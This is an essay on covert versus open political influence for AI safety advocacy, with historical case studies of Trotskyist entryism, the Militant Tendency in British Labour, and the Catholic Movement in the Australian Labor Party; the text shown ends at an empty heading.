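# Covert and Open Influence Strategies for AI Safety: Legitimacy and the Risk of Backlash

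## What counts as covert influence, and what legitimacy means

Covert influence means trying to shape an institution's decisions while hiding who is acting, who pays, who coordinates the effort or what the actors want. Open influence has the same purpose but does not hide those facts. Political parties, churches, companies, intelligence agencies and charities have tried both.

People who believe that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe now face this choice. Suppose a dozen of them form a group to persuade a government to regulate the most advanced AI systems. They might place staff in legislators' offices, draft rules and pay for advertisements. They must also decide how much to say about themselves. Some officials will stop listening if the group announces that one rich donor pays for everything and that its members fear human extinction. But if the group leaves this out and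 a journalist discovers it, officials may stop listening to the group and to anyone like it. Such a reaction is usually called backlash when it harms a group, its allies or its cause beyond the decision at stake.

### AI safety, its money and its methods

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. It includes advocacy for laws and standards, as well as technical research on alignment, the problem of keeping very capable systems obedient to human instructions and values. Much of this work stems from the fear that such systems could escape human control and destroy humanity, a fear that has spread well beyond specialists. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of that outcome.

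Much of AI safety's early money, and many of its early people, came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. Forlini traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Malaria and farm animals were early causes. Some adherents, who call themselves longtermists, came to think that protecting future generations from catastrophe should take priority, and AI safety became a major focus for them. The movement and the field overlap but are not the same. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, credits effective altruism with helping to shape and fund parts of AI safety. Scribner also notes that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei, who lead the AI company Anthropic,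 has identified as an effective altruist, although *Time* found deep ties to the movement among the company's early staff and funders. Trump administration officials, who attacked the movement by name in September 2026, have mostly ignored the distinction between the movement and the field.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a major funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that the couple has donated over $4 billion to many causes with its help, and that it has made AI safety grants since 2015. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its staff recently recommended more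 than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. An official who hears from both may not realise that they share a funder, though Coefficient Giving does not hide this.

For most of its history, the AI safety field has relied on the inside game, using expert advice and private persuasion rather than public campaigning. Its practitioners took jobs at AI companies, in government and at think tanks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* links this approach to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute, and testing and transparency requirements in the European Union's AI Act. President Trump later rescinded the order, and the EU moved to dilute and delay its Act. Other activists have since turned to protests and hunger strikes. Opponents have organised too, with the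 venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of political committees that launched with more than $100 million to support candidates who share its "pro-AI agenda".

The inside game is quiet, but it need not be covert. A legislative aide whose official biography names the foundation that pays the salary is playing the inside game openly. Even a noisy street protest can be covert if a company hired the crowd. This is astroturfing, the practice of presenting a campaign that a few people run or pay for as a spontaneous movement of ordinary citizens.

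### What a group can hide, and how thoroughly

Accusations of covert influence tend to run together several facts that a group might conceal. There are at least five:

- Membership, or who belongs. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, infiltrated one small underground communist party so heavily that in some cells its informers outnumbered the real members.
- Founders, or who set the organisation up and directs it. A front group appears independent while another organisation founds, funds or steers it from out of sight.
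- Money. In the United States a nonprofit registered under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code can usually spend on politics without naming its donors, which is why journalists call such bodies dark money groups.
- Coordination. Ten letters from ten experts impress a senator more than one letter with ten signatures, unless the senator learns that a single office drafted all ten.
- Real aims or beliefs. In 2015 *The Daily Telegraph*, a conservative British newspaper, encouraged Conservative sympathisers to join the Labour Party for £3 and vote for the left-wing Jeremy Corbyn as leader, in the hope of making Labour unelectable.

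In the *Telegraph* case, the coordination was public because anyone could read the plan in print, but each person who acted on it had to hide their motive from the party that took their £3. A group can be open about one fact and secretive about another, so asking only whether it is hiding something is too blunt. An AI policy expert, for example, might name every funder but never mention that they expect human extinction within ten years.

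Unlike a political party, effective altruism has no membership list, and people's involvement ranges from having signed a pledge to having once taken a grant. When someone does not volunteer the label, it can be hard to tell whether they are concealing an allegiance or do not have one.

Concealment also comes in degrees. The most open case is a fact declared publicly, as when Coefficient Giving names Good Ventures as its founding partner on its website. A fact can instead be private but disclosed on request. For example, a think tank might leave its donors off its website but send the list to any reporter or legislative committee that asks. This protects only people who already know there is something to ask about. A fact can also go undisclosed. When Coefficient Giving turned its programmes into funds that outside donors could join, it promised in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) to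 list on each fund's page the contributors "who agree to be named", so a donor who does not agree stays off the page. The most concealed case is active denial, as when a party official asks a member whether an organised faction exists and the member, who belongs to it, says no.

One organisation can thus sit at two of these points at once, declaring its main funder and withholding others. This doesn't imply bad intent, since donors want privacy for many reasons and disclosure takes work. Coefficient Giving once published notes from nearly every conversation it had with experts, but stopped because "radical transparency didn't scale well". Still, an outsider cannot easily tell a mundane omission from a strategic one. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a forum post that tallies the field's funders, relied on Coefficient Giving's public grants because its writer, though sympathetic and trying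 to be accurate, did not know the total of the nonpublic ones.

The step from withholding a fact to denying it is the largest on this scale. A group that discloses late can say that it wanted privacy or simply forgot, but it has very few excuses if it lied when asked.

### Entryism

Entryism means joining a larger organisation, the host, as an organised group to change its policy or leadership. The tactic that made the word famous was public, although people often use the word as if secrecy were part of its meaning.

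In February 1934 far-right riots in Paris brought down the French government, and the Socialist and Communist parties, until then bitter rivals, moved towards a united front against fascism. According to Bolshevik Tendency's sympathetic account, *The ‘French Turn’* (2020), this threatened to sideline the Communist League, the few hundred French followers of the exiled Russian revolutionary Leon Trotsky. In *The League Faced with a Turn*, Trotsky (1934) advised them to join the Socialist Party (SFIO).

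Trotsky based his argument on the League's weakness. He thought its ideas were sound but that it had become an isolated propaganda group, which expected each Socialist to accept its doctrine, quit a mass party and join the readers of a small newspaper, *La Vérité*. Inside the SFIO, the League would form a faction and submit to party discipline. In return, it would have constant contact with tens of thousands of workers and could test its slogans on them daily. He scorned covering up the League's isolation with diplomatic notes to the bigger parties, writing, "The relationship of forces has to be changed, not concealed."

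The League took the advice publicly. In La Vérité's *Why We Adhere to the SFIO* (1934), a declaration published that August, its members said they were entering the party "with our program and our ideas" and "without any ulterior motives", and asked only to defend their views as any other tendency could. Their membership, coordination and programme were therefore on the record. Their ultimate aim was perhaps slightly less open. In his July text, Trotsky held to the goal of a new party and a new International, and compared the League to an embryo in need of "covering and nourishment", whereas the declaration used the milder language of a regrouping on the road to a single revolutionary party. But the League had proclaimed its larger goal before, and the Socialist leaders could hardly have missed it.

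Some of the League's own members objected to entry, but not because they thought it dishonest. According to the League for the Fifth International's *The Entry Tactic*, a group around Pierre Naville denounced entry as a capitulation, split away over it, and then joined the SFIO too.

The Trotskyists were open about their presence in the SFIO, but their stay was short. The party expelled their leading members in 1935, together with leaders of its Paris youth organisation. Trotsky called the expulsions "a fact of major importance" in his preface to a pamphlet by the youth secretary, Zeller (1936). A host may expel an organised group it knows all about because it dislikes the programme or fears the competition, so an expulsion does not by itself prove that the host was punishing concealment.

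Hidden entry belongs mostly to a later doctrine. In February 1952 Michel Pablo, then a leader of the Fourth International, the world body of Trotskyist parties, proposed entry as a general tactic. *The Building of the Revolutionary Party* (Pablo, 1952) exempted only parties in countries without strong Communist or social-democratic organisations. The tactic became known as "entrism sui generis", or entry of a special kind. According to the World Socialist Web Site, which speaks for Pablo's opponents within Trotskyism, it differed from earlier entry in its purpose, because earlier entrants were still trying to build an independent organisation, while Pablo's were to try to push the host to the left.

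That change of purpose lengthened the stay, which made secrecy attractive. A group that expects to leave within a year or two can risk expulsion, but one that means to stay for decades cannot, and the Communist parties of the 1950s did not tolerate known Trotskyists. Where a host forbade rival organisations in its ranks, long-term entrants had a strong reason to become a hidden faction, with its own discipline and programme, which the host did not know of or had not accepted. Brazil's Workers' Party lets organised tendencies operate openly, so they do not have this reason to hide, and people do not usually call what they do entryism.

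Entryism can also hurt the people who use it. In *Entryism in Theory, in Practice, and in Crisis*, Webber studied Trotskyists in New Brunswick, Canada, who in 1970 helped create a branch of the Waffle, a movement within the New Democratic Party. Their quarrels over how to apply entryist theory helped destroy the branch by the end of 1971 and fatally damaged the province's young Trotskyist movement.

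### Two senses of legitimacy

When a concealed group is exposed, critics commonly call it illegitimate, and they may mean either of two things, which Buchanan and Keohane distinguish in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological or descriptive sense if people widely believe that it has that right. The descriptive sense owes most to the German sociologist Max Weber. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber treated legitimacy as faith in an order, whether that faith rests on tradition, a ruler's charisma or trust in legality.

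The definitions need some adjustment for advocacy groups, which do not rule anybody. Researchers have already made a similar adjustment for companies. *Legitimacy in the Literature* (Stephens, Azizzadeh and Au, 2025) reviews studies of corporate carbon-cutting and distinguishes conduct that people perceive as meeting their norms from conduct that actually meets them. It compares this to speeding, which is illegal whether or not the police catch the driver. Most of the studies it reviews looked only at perception. For a group trying to influence government, descriptive legitimacy means that others accept it as entitled to testify, advise and hold posts. Normative legitimacy means that it deserves to be accepted.

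A group can deserve acceptance without having it. In a 1961 Gallup poll, 22% of respondents approved of the Freedom Riders, black and white activists who rode interstate buses together through the American South to challenge segregation, and 61% disapproved (Civil Rights Movement Archive). Martin Luther King's unfavourable rating was 63% in 1966 (CNN, 2022), but by 2011, 94% of Americans viewed him favourably (Pew Research Center, 2023). Approval is a rough measure of legitimacy, since a person can dislike a march and still accept the marchers' right to hold it, but King's right to campaign was surely no weaker in 1966 than it looked in 2011.

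The reverse case is a front group that nobody has exposed. Legislators invite it to testify as an independent voice and reporters quote it, so its descriptive legitimacy is high, but only because they are mistaken about who is speaking. On Weber's account, nothing is wrong until the mistake is discovered. The political theorist David Beetham, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, took a position between the two senses of legitimacy. He held that power is legitimate when people could justify it in terms of their own beliefs, whatever they currently think of it. By that standard, legislators who believe that witnesses should disclose their funders would have had no good reason to accept this one. The group's legitimacy is therefore damaged from the start, provided that the audience would have cared about the hidden fact. The publicity test, which condemns any policy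 affecting others that could succeed only if kept secret from them, would give much the same result.

King's ratings are less encouraging for a concealed group than they may seem to people who expect history to vindicate them. The Americans who disliked King in 1966 knew who was marching and what the marchers were demanding, so Americans could later change their minds about both.

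## Militant inside the British Labour Party, 1964 to 1991

In 1964 about 40 Trotskyists in the British Labour Party launched a newspaper called *Militant*. They and their recruits belonged to a disciplined organisation, usually called the Militant Tendency, which had branches, subscriptions and paid organisers and grew to about 8,000 members in the mid-1980s. For most of the 27 years after the launch, they insisted that they were only the newspaper's readers and sellers. Labour's leaders had good evidence of the organisation by 1975 but expelled nobody for belonging to it until 1983.

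### A newspaper with branches

Militant had a practical reason to call its members "supporters". *The New Vanguardists* (Ferguson, 2021), a thesis on Militant in Liverpool, quotes the Labour rule that threatened it. The rule denied affiliation to any outside political organisation that had its "own Programme, Principles and Policy for distinctive and separate propaganda", had branches in the constituencies, promoted its own candidates or owed allegiance to a political body abroad. A further provision barred members of such an organisation, known as a "party within a party", from Labour membership. Anyone who admitted to belonging to one could therefore lose their Labour membership, but Labour had no rule against reading a newspaper.

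The five members of the editorial board, who led the organisation, kept to this story and actively denied that the organisation existed when Labour's executive questioned them. In its report of the hearing at which they lost their membership, *Militant* (1983) stated that it was a newspaper and that "there is no connection with any organisation". It added that the capitalist press had invented the Militant Tendency.

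Minutes of Militant's branch meetings contradict the denial. They came from Michael Gregory, a new Labour Party member in Blackburn who had joined Militant and disliked what he found. In the summer of 1982 he went to the local MP, Jack Straw, and agreed to act as a mole. The minutes, which Ferguson reproduces, record that Militant had 138 full-time organisers in October 1982. Peter Taaffe, the paper's editor, had told a Labour inquiry that it employed 64 full-time staff besides the editorial board. By 1986 the journalist Michael Crick put the number of full-timers above 300, compared with about 200 for the Labour Party itself.

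The minutes also show what life inside Militant was like. Headquarters instructed the 17-member Blackburn branch to split in two, and it did so despite "strong dissension". In Preston, members were reminded of Militant's "military style leadership" and considered expelling a man who was lazy, missed meetings and paid too little in subscriptions. The Blackburn branch advised a trainee organiser to stay on state benefits. Members were also told that Militant's parliamentary candidates would deny belonging to it, and that members should understand why.

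A defector's papers deserve some suspicion, and *Militant* dismissed Gregory's report as smears and tales of secret caucuses. But when Ferguson asked Taaffe about the minutes in 2018, Taaffe did not call them forgeries. He replied that many groups in Labour kept minutes, collected money and imposed discipline, and that Militant was simply better organised. Taaffe's own history of the group also records 354 "organised supporters" in early 1972 and 1,000 by May 1976. The minutes record 3,500 in November 1982.

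Many of these recruits were teenagers and students. By 1972 Militant held a majority on the national committee of the Labour Party Young Socialists, the party's youth section, and could use the section to recruit and to gain a voice higher in the party. The youth section had a seat on Labour's National Executive Committee, which governs the party between annual conferences. A Militant candidate won that seat in 1974 by 143 votes to 18, according to Socialist World's *Forty years since expulsion of Militant Editorial Board*, an article from Militant's political successors. In 1976 the executive appointed Andy Bevan, a known Militant supporter, as paid national youth officer over the objections of the prime minister, James Callaghan.

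Local parties were harder to win but often very weak. In an internal document of 1974, Militant described many of them as "shells dominated by politically dead men and women" that an influx of new members would change. Accounts differ on how the change came about. Robert Kilroy-Silk, a Labour MP near Liverpool, wrote that Militant supporters jeered and heckled older members until many stopped attending. Taaffe credited his side's hard work in doing the routine canvassing and moving the resolutions. Both could be true, because the members who keep attending a ward meeting of twenty people can decide its votes.

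### Six years of evidence

Reg Underhill, Labour's national agent, who supervised the party's regional staff, was the first official investigator. In 1964 he reported that six of the 11 members of the Young Socialists' national committee were under Trotskyist influence. In November 1975 he gave the executive a dossier compiled from regional reports and the 1974 document, in which Militant also said it aimed to elect about six MPs. He concluded that there was "a central organisation associated with Militant", with its own members and full-time organisers.

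The executive voted by 16 to 12 to take no action on the report. Newspapers soon reported its main points, so Militant's existence became public knowledge, although Militant denied it and the party would not publish the proof. *The Fightback of the Traditional Right in the Labour Party* (Hayter, 2004) traces what happened next through party archives and interviews. A subcommittee of five looked at Underhill's documents in 1977 and accepted that Militant held secret meetings, but advised against disciplinary action and recommended political education and a membership drive instead. The executive agreed, and refused to circulate the documents outside the subcommittee.

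Underhill retired to the House of Lords in 1979 and obtained ten more documents. The executive again declined to publish but told him he was free to do so, and in 1980 he posted his report to every constituency party and trade union at his own expense. That December he wrote again to say that Militant was acting as a party within a party. He received a four-line reply saying that the executive would take no action.

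Some of this reluctance came from sympathy with Militant's policies, since the left then controlled the executive. But much of it came from memories of the 1950s, when Labour's right wing had disciplined left-wingers who were not in any secret organisation. The party had abolished its list of banned groups in 1973, and Michael Foot, who became leader in 1980, had once been expelled himself. Many people who disliked Militant believed that if it was expelled, they would be next, and they had some grounds for thinking so. John Golding, a leading right-winger on the executive, told a television interviewer in 1982 that other far-left groups were also a threat, though they had broken no rule, and that the party would have to deal with them separately.

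By the end of 1981 the evidence against Militant had changed little, but Labour was in far worse trouble. A group of senior politicians had left to found the Social Democratic Party, and in November the new party and its Liberal allies stood at 43% in the polls to Labour's 28%. A private caucus of union leaders, the St Ermins Group, had just used its votes to put several moderates on the executive. Ten Labour MPs went to Foot's office and told him that the parliamentary party would split unless he denounced Militant. Hayter infers that this meeting took place shortly before 9 December, when a committee of the executive voted by 10 to 9 for an inquiry.

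### The register and the first expulsions

In June 1982, Ron Hayward, Labour's general secretary, and David Hughes, Underhill's successor, reported that Militant was a "well-organised caucus, centrally controlled", and rejected the claim that it existed only to support a newspaper. The quotation appears in *Labour's U-Turns* (1983), a briefing note from the Conservative Research Department, which had a partisan interest in Labour's difficulties but reported them fairly accurately.

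Hayward and Hughes proposed a register of unaffiliated groups rather than expulsions. Each group would have to declare its aims, officers, employees, membership and accounts. This would have required most factions to disclose this information to stay in the party, but Hayward and Hughes ruled that Militant, as it then stood, could not qualify. The party conference approved the register that autumn by 5,173,000 votes to 1,565,000. The majority came from trade unions, each of which cast a single block vote for all its affiliated members. The constituency parties were overwhelmingly against.

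Militant applied to join the register anyway. According to *Militant* (1982), the executive never considered the application. The editors offered to open their annual rally to ordinary party members and the press, and asked several times what else they should change, but got no answer. Their offer was limited, though, because they could not honestly have declared 138 organisers and a set of branch accounts while maintaining that there was no organisation.

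The editors also went to court, where they argued that the executive had condemned them without showing them the evidence. In December 1982 Mr Justice Nourse refused to stop the proceedings. By *Militant*'s own account, he said they would have had a strong case if they had come sooner, because a fair hearing required the evidence and Hayward and Hughes had published only their conclusions. *Militant* also reported that a barrister acting for Labour had warned the general secretary that the party was singling Militant out, and that without a list of banned groups it had no constitutional basis for expelling the editors.

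The executive first declared Militant ineligible for affiliation, then in February 1983 voted 19 to 9 to expel the five editors, who had still not seen the evidence. Tony Benn, the best-known figure on Labour's left, had written beforehand that this would deny them natural justice. The conference upheld the expulsions in October by about five million votes to one and a half million. The unions again decided the vote, and Socialist World claims that 80% of constituency delegates voted against the expulsions.

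Removing Militant's leaders did not destroy it. In May 1983 Labour won control of Liverpool's council on a programme that Militant had shaped, and in June two Militant supporters, Terry Fields and Dave Nellist, entered Parliament as Labour MPs. Militant's membership roughly doubled over the next few years. Meanwhile, local parties began their own expulsions. Blackburn expelled six people based on Gregory's evidence, after police had cleared protesters from the meeting, and the national executive confirmed the decision in April 1984 by 14 votes to 12.

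### Liverpool

Only a minority of Liverpool's Labour councillors supported Militant. Militant's power came from the District Labour Party, a body of delegates from wards and unions that gave the councillors binding instructions. Taaffe remembers the body's meetings as open debates. Peter Kilfoyle, who worked for Labour in the region, told Ferguson that the meetings intimidated councillors, although he thought the councillors should have stood up for themselves.

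The council refused to cut jobs or services and demanded more money from Margaret Thatcher's government, which made some concessions in 1984. In June 1985 the council voted for an illegal budget that would have left it unable to pay its staff by the end of the financial year. That September, to satisfy employment law, it sent redundancy notices to its whole workforce of about 31,000, promising to take everyone back once it had beaten the government. The unions rejected the plan. At the party conference a few weeks later, Neil Kinnock, who had succeeded Foot as leader, attacked the Labour council for hiring taxis to deliver redundancy notices to its own workers.

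Kinnock attacked what Militant had done with power in public view, and this helped to turn opinion against it after a decade of dossiers had failed to do so. By then the left was less willing to defend Militant. The left-wing weekly *Tribune* had opposed any disciplinary measures in 1982, but by 1985 it accepted those that local parties took themselves, according to a 1985 article in New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2026). The article attributed Militant's isolation partly to its "organisational exclusiveness", and also to its political differences from others on the left and Labour's drift to the right.

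The executive suspended the Liverpool party in November 1985 and sent in an inquiry team. Fairness again became a legal problem when a court ruled that the eight people who had conducted the inquiry could not also judge the accused. In March 1986 seven left-wing members walked out of the hearing, leaving it one short of its quorum of 15. The executive changed the quorum and started again. The Socialist Party's *Appendix 1*, a chronology by Militant's successors, records that the executive expelled Tony Mulhearn, the president of the Liverpool party, at 1 a.m. on the first day of the new hearings. Hayter counts eight expulsions in Liverpool, and Ferguson counts twelve out of sixteen people charged.

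These cases drew much attention, but Labour expelled few people. Militant counted 219 expulsions by August 1991, less than 3% of its peak membership. Militant also lost ground when Labour closed down the Young Socialists as Militant had known them and local parties became less active. Its delegates at Labour's conference fell from more than fifty in the mid-1980s to a handful. In 1991 most of Militant's leaders decided to organise openly outside Labour, and that summer Militant backed a candidate against the official Labour one in a Liverpool by-election. Labour expelled Fields and Nellist the same year. Ted Grant, Militant's chief theorist, thought that leaving threw away forty years of work over about 250 expulsions, and he split from the majority to stay in Labour.

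### Punished for its politics?

Militant said that it had argued openly for its policies and that Labour expelled it because it could not answer them. An article in *Militant* (1982) called the party rule "merely the pretext for what is in fact a political attack". Taaffe still held this view forty years later. He said that Labour's right wing had tolerated Militant as long as its young members did the dull work, and had turned on it when they began to win seats.

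Much of this is right. Militant sold its programme on street corners every week, and nobody who voted for Bevan or Fields could have had much doubt about where they stood. The timing suggests a political motive, since the executive had ignored the same evidence for six years and acted only when its majority changed and an election was approaching. Labour also applied its rules unevenly, declaring other groups, including Labour Friends of Israel, ineligible for the register but threatening only Militant with expulsion.

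The St Ermins Group, which helped bring about the expulsions, was itself covert. Hayter, a member according to Ferguson, writes that most of the party had never heard of it and that it worked without Foot's knowledge. Its union leaders agreed in private how to cast their votes to control the executive. *Chapter Nineteen* of Taaffe's history, published by Militant's successor, the Socialist Party, makes a similar complaint about Solidarity, a more public grouping of the Labour right that also held closed meetings. Unlike Militant, the St Ermins Group had no separate programme and took no position on national policy, so it probably did not break the rule that Militant broke. But Labour never punished it for hiding its coordination.

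The defence fails on the facts of organisation. Militant had branches, a programme, its own discipline and candidates who owed their first loyalty to it, and either of the first two was enough to breach the rule. Its leaders denied to Labour's inquiry and to the executive that it was organised this way. The denial mattered to other members too, because they could not tell which speakers at a ward meeting had settled their line at a caucus beforehand. A party can reasonably want to know that, even if it does not object to what the speakers say.

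The Labour rule that Militant broke concerned separate organisation and did not mention secrecy. Militant would have broken it even if it had been open, and much sooner, so its punishment does not show that Labour was punishing it for lying. Concealment gave the group years to grow, partly because it gave a reluctant executive an excuse to do nothing. It also weakened the editors' position when they asked for fair treatment, because they were demanding to see proof of something they knew to be true.

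### Momentum

Momentum, which supporters of Jeremy Corbyn founded in 2015 after he became Labour leader, shows how a similar faction fared when it operated openly. Like Militant, it had members, staff and local groups, and worked to change Labour's policies and choose its candidates. But it recruited under its own name, and from 2017 it required its members to belong to Labour. Its founder, Jon Lansman, won a seat on the national executive in 2018 without having to hide his connection to Momentum.

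Some opponents nonetheless called the new left-wingers entryists. Labour's deputy leader, Tom Watson, spoke of Trotskyists in the party, which prompted a Trotskyist website to republish *History and lessons of the Militant Tendency part one* (2004) by Sewell, a former member of Militant's editorial board. Momentum also had the party leader's support, which Militant never had. In 2021, under Keir Starmer, the executive banned Socialist Appeal, the group that Grant had founded after the split and that Sewell had helped to lead. Socialist Appeal had operated under its own name for almost thirty years. Momentum, which was far larger, remained in the party.

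## The Catholic Movement inside the Australian Labor Party, 1941 to 1957

Unlike the British Labour Party in its Militant years, the Australian Labor Party split after its leader attacked a hidden faction. The split came in 1955, and the party did not govern the country again until 1972. The faction was the Catholic Social Studies Movement (the Movement), a Church-funded organisation of Catholic laymen. Its leader, B. A. Santamaria, was a Melbourne law graduate and Catholic newspaper editor who did not belong to the Labor Party.

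### Cell against cell

The Movement began in response to communists in the trade unions. Communist Party membership peaked at 23,000 in 1944, according to the National Museum of Australia's *ALP split*. By 1945 communists controlled the unions of the waterside workers, miners and ironworkers, among others. They and their allies also made up a majority of delegates to the national union congress (Easson 2016, *Unusually Lethal*). Unions voted at Labor conferences, so whoever ran a union could also influence the party.

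Gietzelt's *In defence of Dr Herbert Vere Evatt* dates the Movement's first meeting to August 1941, at Santamaria's home. Gietzelt, later a Labor senator, fiercely opposed the Movement but took many of his facts from Catholic writers and from Santamaria's own books. In January 1942 Daniel Mannix, the Archbishop of Melbourne, agreed to help pay for the work and asked each parish priest to nominate two reliable men. The Australian bishops officially approved the Movement in September 1945.

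Members pledged "not to disclose to any person whatsoever" outside the Movement anything about its existence or activities, even after leaving it. *The flawed history of the movement and the Labor split* (Corcoran, 2001) quotes the pledge from a doctoral thesis whose author had access to Santamaria's papers. Santamaria modelled the Movement's structure on that of his communist opponents. He wrote in his memoirs that the fight should be "cadre against cadre, cell against cell, fraction against fraction", a fraction being a disciplined communist group inside a union. *B. A. Santamaria*, by Costar and Strangio, reports that a portrait of Lenin stood on the family mantelpiece for many years.

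The Movement did much of its work through organisations that operated openly. In 1945 the New South Wales Labor Party's annual conference voted to set up Industrial Groups to promote Labor candidates in union elections, and other states soon followed, as Labor History's *Labor and the Cold War* records. The Groups' members, known as Groupers, came from every denomination, and some had no religion. A union member could therefore see that Labor backed a candidate, but not that a Catholic organisation with its own discipline might be behind the campaign. Easson calls the Movement in many ways the driving force of the Groups, though it did not dominate them in every union. By 1953 the Movement and the Groups had together driven the communists out of most of the major unions.

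### The letter to Mannix

That success left the Movement with a working organisation and much less to do. Some Catholics wanted it to return to religious work. Costar and Strangio write that after 1953 the Movement turned to changing the Labor Party itself, by excluding people who did not share the Movement's view of foreign affairs and pressing for Catholic social policies. The turn seems to have begun earlier, judging by the Movement's own conferences. In 1951 the national conference resolved to win as many delegates as possible to Labor conferences. In 1952 it told officers to "devote full attention" to preselections, the ballots in which Labor chose its parliamentary candidates, and to try to secure control of the party's federal executive and conference by that July.

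Santamaria stated the larger aim most plainly in a confidential letter to Mannix in December 1952. He wrote that within a few years the Movement should be able to "completely transform the ...". It could then bring large numbers of members into the state and federal parliaments who were able to carry out "a Christian social program". As far as he could see, nobody in the English-speaking world had had such an opportunity "since the advent of Protestantism". His programme included settling Catholic families on small farms, because he thought Catholics lost their faith in cities.

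Labor's members did not see this letter while they were fighting over the Movement. It seems to have become public only in 1982, when Gerard Henderson, a former assistant to Santamaria, discussed it in a book about the Movement and the bishops. *Crusader or conspirator?* (Duncan, 2015) reports that Santamaria had given Henderson most of the Movement's files, and that the two parted ways when Henderson's book was more critical than Santamaria expected.

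Henderson later said that Santamaria's agenda was best read as a politically naive man's application for continued funding. Duncan, a priest and historian of the Movement, finds this hard to credit. Henderson's reading is plausible because people seeking money from an archbishop tend to promise a great deal. Costar and Strangio also doubt that anyone, least of all an outsider, could have captured so large and varied a party, and they add that working in secret let Santamaria claim more influence than he had. But Duncan also has a point, because the conference instructions set out the same plan and went to the people who were to carry it out, not to a donor.

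Many of the Movement's own members did not know the whole plan. According to Corcoran, Santamaria presented himself to ordinary members as a leader against communism, to senior members as the organiser of a takeover of the Labor Party, and only to Mannix and a few others as the builder of a state run on Catholic principles. Corcoran opposed the Movement and had given evidence against it at a Labor inquiry in 1954. But Robert Murray, a historian whom Corcoran considers far too kind to Santamaria, also thought that many supporters had joined to beat communists in their unions and had no intention of crusading for Santamaria's social and foreign policies.

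### Why Evatt spoke

H. V. Evatt, who exposed the Movement, had earlier sought out Santamaria and asked the Movement for help. A former High Court judge and foreign minister, Evatt became Labor's federal leader in 1951, and until 1954 he was in what *The Great Labor Split* (Fitzgerald, 2025) calls a "factional marriage of convenience" with the party's anti-communist wing.

The arrangement depended on Evatt winning. *The Consequences of Losing in 1954* (Easson, 2024) reports that Labor led the polls before the federal election of 29 May 1954, which it lost. A Soviet diplomat, Vladimir Petrov, had defected shortly before the vote, and Evatt accused the government of staging the affair to win votes. According to the Museum of Australian Democracy's *The Split*, Labor's anti-communists thought this theory amounted to a defence of communism.

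Bill Hayden, who later led the party, called Evatt's attack on the Movement a "desperate and inexcusably selfish effort to save his sagging leadership". Gietzelt, who quotes this to refute it, says that union leaders persuaded Evatt to act, chiefly Tom Dougherty of the Australian Workers' Union, the country's largest union. The Movement wanted to replace that union's leaders, who were not communists, with its own people. Dougherty knew something of these plans because one of his officials, Joe Bukowski, had joined the organisers under a promise of secrecy and was reporting to him. In June 1954 the union and its allies tried to restrain the Groups at the New South Wales Labor conference and lost by 348 votes to 76.

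These explanations are broadly compatible. Dougherty had a real grievance and some inside knowledge, and Evatt now needed his support. It is hard to believe that Evatt discovered the danger only in October 1954, since he had known Santamaria well enough to ask for his help. But Evatt's accusation could still be true even if he made it for selfish reasons.

### Exposure and denial

In September 1954 Alan Reid, a political journalist, published a profile of Santamaria in the Sydney *Sun* that portrayed him as a Svengali-like figure who directed others from out of sight. On 5 October Evatt issued a statement blaming Labor's defeat on a small minority of members, mostly in Victoria. The Parliamentary Education Office's *The Labor Party split* quotes him as saying they had become "increasingly disloyal to the Labor movement and to Labor leadership". Evatt did not name the Movement, but the *Sydney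 Morning Herald* described it correctly in two articles over the next two days.

At the end of October another Sydney paper printed a letter from Robert Holt, a former minister for lands in Victoria. Holt alleged that Santamaria and a state politician, Frank Scully, had asked him to open public land to Italian settlers with foreign capital. When he refused, Holt said, Santamaria told him he might not be in the next parliament. Santamaria sued for libel, then dropped the case in April 1955 without explanation.

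Santamaria also denied the central charge, saying in January 1955 that "There is no Catholic organisation seeking to dominate the Labor Party" and citing Archbishop Mannix as his witness. Two years earlier, he had written to Mannix about transforming the party's leadership. Frank McManus, a senior figure in both the Victorian Labor Party and the Movement, told the party's inquiry that he was not a member of the Movement, according to Corcoran. Santamaria did not publicly admit that the Movement existed until about 18 months after Evatt's statement.

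Corcoran believes that newspapers had long known about the Movement and kept quiet because a divided Labor Party suited the conservatives. His evidence is mainly the lack of coverage, but the Movement may simply have been hard to report on because its members had sworn not to mention it.

### The split

Labor's federal executive held an inquiry and dismissed the party's Victorian leadership in November 1954. It called a state conference for February 1955 to choose new leaders. The Movement's forces boycotted the conference, insisting that the old leadership was still legitimate. Easson thinks the boycott was a huge mistake, because they might have won some or many of the positions. It also lost them allies who were anti-communist but not Catholic, and who now saw them as factional extremists.

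Two Victorian delegations went to the national conference in Hobart in March. The conference admitted the new one and shut out the old, then abolished the Industrial Groups nationwide. The majorities were narrow enough that a few moderate Victorian delegates might have changed the result. On 7 April the party formally expelled all the prominent Victorians with links to the Movement or the Groups. According to Papers Past's *New Labour Party in Australia*, seven federal members of parliament formed a breakaway party, the Australian Labor Party (Anti-Communist), and Evatt suggested calling it "the Santamaria group".

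The new party's first major act was to bring down Victoria's Labor government. On 20 April, 11 of the expelled members of the state parliament voted with the opposition on a motion of no confidence. At the state election in May, the new party won 12.6% of the vote but only one seat, Scully's. Labor fell to 20 seats, and the Liberals won 34.

### The price

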